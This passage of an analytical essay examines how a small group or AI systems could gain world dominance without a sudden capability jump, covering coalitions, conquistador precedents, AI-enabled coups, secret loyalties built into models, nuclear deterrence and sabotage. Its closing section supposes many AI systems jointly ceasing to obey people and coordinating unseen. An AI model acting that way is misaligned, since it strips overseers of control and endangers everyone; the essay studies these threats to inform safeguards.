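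Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few very talented people talking face to face. The coalition would also have to keep its discoveries from the leader, and each new member would make that harder. Kokotajlo argued that a successful coalition would be another project, which could have its own decisive strategic advantage. That is true, but a coalition that did most of the world's AI research would not be a small group. The original argument would be weakened only if a few people controlled the coalition, which Kokotajlo thought likely.

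The members of a coalition might also distrust each other. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them team up, they can outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and a national government could keep its country from splitting up.

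Followers can also try to slow the leader down. In some of Sytsma's simulations, the follower waited until the leader's income was five times its own before trying to restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research. If the leader's technology did not reinforce itself, the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases that would otherwise have reached one. If the technology did reinforce itself, the policy prevented such a gap in only 12 percent of those cases, or about 25 percent if the follower acted early.

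## Could a small group take control without outgrowing everyone?

Christiano and Kokotajlo both expect that governments would intervene if a company grew enormously powerful through AI. In the discussion under Grace's guide, Christiano wrote that a dominant firm is much more likely to have others confiscate its assets by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. Kokotajlo doubts that any company could take over the world just by selling products, because sooner or later a government would tax or nationalise it, or others would copy it.

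*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes Christiano as accepting that a major power could pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", though he doubts that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagines a corporation taking over the US government through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, "and maybe some skullduggery", rather than by fighting it. He usually also assumes that the company's AI has already taken over the company.

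The growth arithmetic assumes that a group must create new capability until it has as much as everyone else, but in a takeover existing capability can change sides. A group with 0.1 percent of the world's capability would match its opponents if the holders of just under half of the rest joined it, even without any growth. If the holders of four fifths of the rest stayed neutral, the group would need to win over only about a tenth of the world's capability.

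A commenter on Kokotajlo's review therefore suggested treating half of world output as the most a group would need to dominate. A group with that much could probably win by brute force. A group that was unusually good at persuasion might need far less, though nobody knows how much less. Kokotajlo proposed listing the skills that might be enough to dominate and finding a way to measure each.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

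In his 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo criticises the idea that an AI starting in one laboratory would need godlike powers to overcome the rest of the world. His main evidence is the Spanish conquests of the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. A comment under the talk, apparently Kokotajlo's, says that from their equipment he would have expected such forces to beat armies ten times their size, but the empires they defeated were about ten thousand times their size.

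The Spanish had better weapons than their opponents, but these did not make them invincible, and Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times. Kokotajlo says the arquebus, an early gun, took two minutes to reload, so the Spanish fought mostly with swords. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Horses may have mattered more than weapons. Small groups of riders routed thousands of foot soldiers who had never faced cavalry, and European infantry had needed centuries to learn how to stop a charge.

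Cortés also had far more than a few hundred soldiers by the end, and Kokotajlo says 98 percent of them were native allies. Many came from Tlaxcala, a state long at war with the Aztecs. Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey him instead of a rival. The newcomer can start with one small opponent, and each victory brings allies for the next fight.

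If that is right, the size of a conqueror's advantage may be a poor guide to how much he can conquer. One commenter compared conquest to an epidemic, in which a disease just infectious enough to spread can reach a very large population. Another doubted that each conquest makes the next one easier, arguing that Cortés found allies because the Aztecs already had enemies, and that holding the country would have tied down his troops. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring states immediately after the Aztecs fell.

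Capturing rulers also helped the Spanish, though more in Peru than in Mexico. Seizing Atahualpa left the Inca armies without anyone who could order an attack. Cortés seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma in November 1519, but within eight months the Aztecs had turned to new leaders and driven the Spanish out of their capital, killing hundreds. Once in control, the Spanish kept much of the existing government, working through local nobles and taking over the Aztec systems of tribute and forced labour.

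Critics of Kokotajlo's account emphasise disease most. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, between the Spanish retreat and the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor, setting off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that disease can't have reduced the empires' strength by more than about 90 percent, which would still have left the Spanish facing opponents about a thousand times their size. A critic answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people may lose nearly all its ability to organise, so its strength could fall much further. However, most of the deaths came in the century after the conquest, so losses on that scale can't explain the conquest.

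Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spanish did.

These cases show that a conqueror need not start with more capability than its opponents combined, but they are much weaker evidence that a modest lead is enough. Spain's steel, horses and ships were ordinary in Europe, yet the Aztecs met them all at once and had no chance to copy them first. Japan also faced a large technological gap when American warships arrived in 1853, but it had time to adopt Western methods and kept its independence. AI companies trail each other by months and learn from the same research, so a leader could surprise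 its rivals as badly as Spain surprised the Aztecs only if it had hidden a great deal from them.

Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third example, had a smaller technological advantage. Between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who also had guns. But he was trying to control sea trade, and ships and ports were enough for that. He did not rule the great empires inland.

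The British East India Company is a closer precedent for a company capturing a state. In 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after persuading Mir Jafar, who led much of the ruler's army, to change sides. The company gained about £2.5 million at once, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. It never had to outproduce Bengal. But Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773, and the Crown took over its Indian territories in 1858. The Spanish Crown likewise took the government of Mexico from Cortés within a few years of his conquest.

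### Doing without people who can refuse

Every ruler depends on other people's cooperation, as Clive depended on Mir Jafar's soldiers to stand aside. Soldiers have to obey orders and officials have to collect taxes. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

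Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer has to win those people over. The report concludes that a very small group, perhaps even one person, could then seize power in an established democracy.

The danger could arise in several ways. A head of government could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to themselves into the company's systems before other institutions, including the armed forces, come to rely on them. Or a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and gradually gain power by using them for planning, persuasion and weapons research.

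A simple calculation illustrates how much it matters that a plot needs fewer people. Suppose each participant independently has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it:

| People needed | Chance that somebody exposes the plot |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 1% |

If AI replaces the participants a few at a time, the chance of exposure also falls gradually. The AI must be able to do the participants' jobs, and the plotters must control whom it obeys, but its abilities don't have to jump ahead of the past trend.

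The group's AI also doesn't have to be far ahead of anyone else's. If two countries have equally good military AI, but in one of them it obeys only the president, the other country's AI does nothing to protect the first country's citizens from their president. A company can also create exclusive access by withholding its best model, as several did in 2026. Its insiders then have abilities that their fellow citizens lack, even if a rival company is only weeks behind.

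Premise 4 therefore gives less protection against a coup than against a company that tries to outgrow its rivals. Publishing an AI system's design would help other people build one, but it would not change who the army's copies obey. Spreading control of AI matters more than publishing designs. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI companies check their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

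The argument is less convincing for a group that starts outside government. A president who replaces his officials with AI already leads a powerful institution, so he doesn't begin with the tiny share of power that premise 1 describes. An AI company would first have to get its systems into positions of trust. An army would probably take years to hand over its weapons to AI, which would give legislators and officers time to demand safeguards. The plotters would also be at risk themselves, because nobody would be left to stop an AI with its own aims once they had removed the people who could disobey them.

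### From one country to the world

A group that captured the United States would have far less catching up to do than a small company. But other governments would still have their own armies and AI, so the original argument would apply between states.

Christiano concedes that an actor like a major power could pull ahead, so a small group might come to dominate the world by capturing a major power that then outgrows or defeats the others. Both steps would have to succeed, and people in the captured country might resist while the group was still trying to overtake or defeat the other powers.

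After Kokotajlo's talk, a participant asked why nobody has ever ruled the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that as empires grow, communicating over long distances gets harder, and so does holding the empire together once outside enemies seem weak and far away. Another participant estimated that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and soon split in a war of succession. AI might weaken these limits, since a government could send instructions instantly to officials that were all copies of one system.

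Even a very strong country can struggle to control a weak one. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though it was far more powerful than its opponents. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants use stone-age technology and have violently resisted attempts at contact.

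These examples partly reflect what the stronger side was willing to do. Mateusz asks whether a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable harm, and he acknowledges that industrialised countries have little to gain from contacting the Sentinelese. In Iraq, American forces overthrew the government within weeks but then struggled to build a stable one. Occupation might be much easier for a ruler who had no moral limits and could use AI systems to do the work of soldiers and police.

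Nuclear weapons are a greater obstacle because they let a much weaker country deter a stronger one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two levels of military superiority that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals, for example by disabling their infrastructure with cyberattacks, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also prevent retaliation, perhaps because AI had found the rivals' hidden submarines and mobile launchers or made missile defence reliable. Complete world domination, as Bostrom defines it, would seem to require a strategic monopoly.

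The difference between the two levels is large because an attacker would need to stop almost every weapon. If a rival had 100 warheads and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping them all would be only 37 percent. Raising the overall chance to 95 percent would require about a 99.95 percent chance of stopping each warhead. These figures treat each interception as independent, which real ones wouldn't be, since one flaw in a defence could let many warheads through. The United States spent heavily on missile defence in the Cold War without coming close to that level of reliability.

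### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that rivals wouldn't wait for a state to gain a strategic monopoly. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals' security if it keeps control of the system, and endangers everyone if it loses control. Either way, rivals have reason to sabotage the project, or at least threaten to.

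Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with an AI system's training to physical attacks on data centres. They think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that the leading AI powers already face this threat from one another. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would respond to each provocation, let rivals see more of what happens in data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

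Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples of people considering such preventive action. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. These cases show that leaders consider stopping a rival but may decide against it when the attack could start a major war.

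Rivals would have serious difficulty knowing when to act. A large data centre is visible from space, but a satellite can't show whether the AI inside has begun to improve itself quickly. If progress is gradual, rivals have no obvious reason to attack on any particular day. They may risk war over what looks like an ordinary commercial project if they act early, but if they wait for clear proof they may be too late, because in a strong feedback loop the last few doublings might take only weeks each. Sabotage might also only delay the leader, who could rebuild in a better-protected place.

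Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond to critics by restating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. That may be true of a superpower that understands what is happening. A slow takeoff would give it more time to find out and to make its threats believable, whereas a sudden jump might leave it no time. If such threats work, they support the original argument by making dominance without a jump harder. But concern about a rival's advantage gives a government little reason to stop a coup in another country unless the new rulers seem likely to seek power abroad.

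### Many AI systems acting together

Everything so far assumes that one group or project takes control. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo describes another possibility, in which powerful AI systems in many places decide to stop obeying people and form "a new coalition in which AIs call the shots". He compares this to a coup or a revolution.

This could happen without any project having a lead, even if Premises 3 and 4 were both true. Each system might have only a tiny share of the world's power, as long as together they had enough. The spread of knowledge could even make such a takeover easier by putting capable AI into armies, companies and governments worldwide.

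The systems would still have to have similar goals, or at least expect to gain from cooperating, and they would have to coordinate without people noticing. AI systems from competing companies might have different aims, and one of them might report the others. The calculation about human plotters would then apply to them too, provided that each system decides independently. But a million copies of one model might all decide the same way, in which case adding copies would barely raise the chance of exposure.

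People could also lose control without the AI systems planning anything together. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies that hand one decision after another to AI because competitors who use it are faster. Each choice seems sensible at the time, but eventually people can't switch the systems off without wrecking the economy or leaving their country defenceless.
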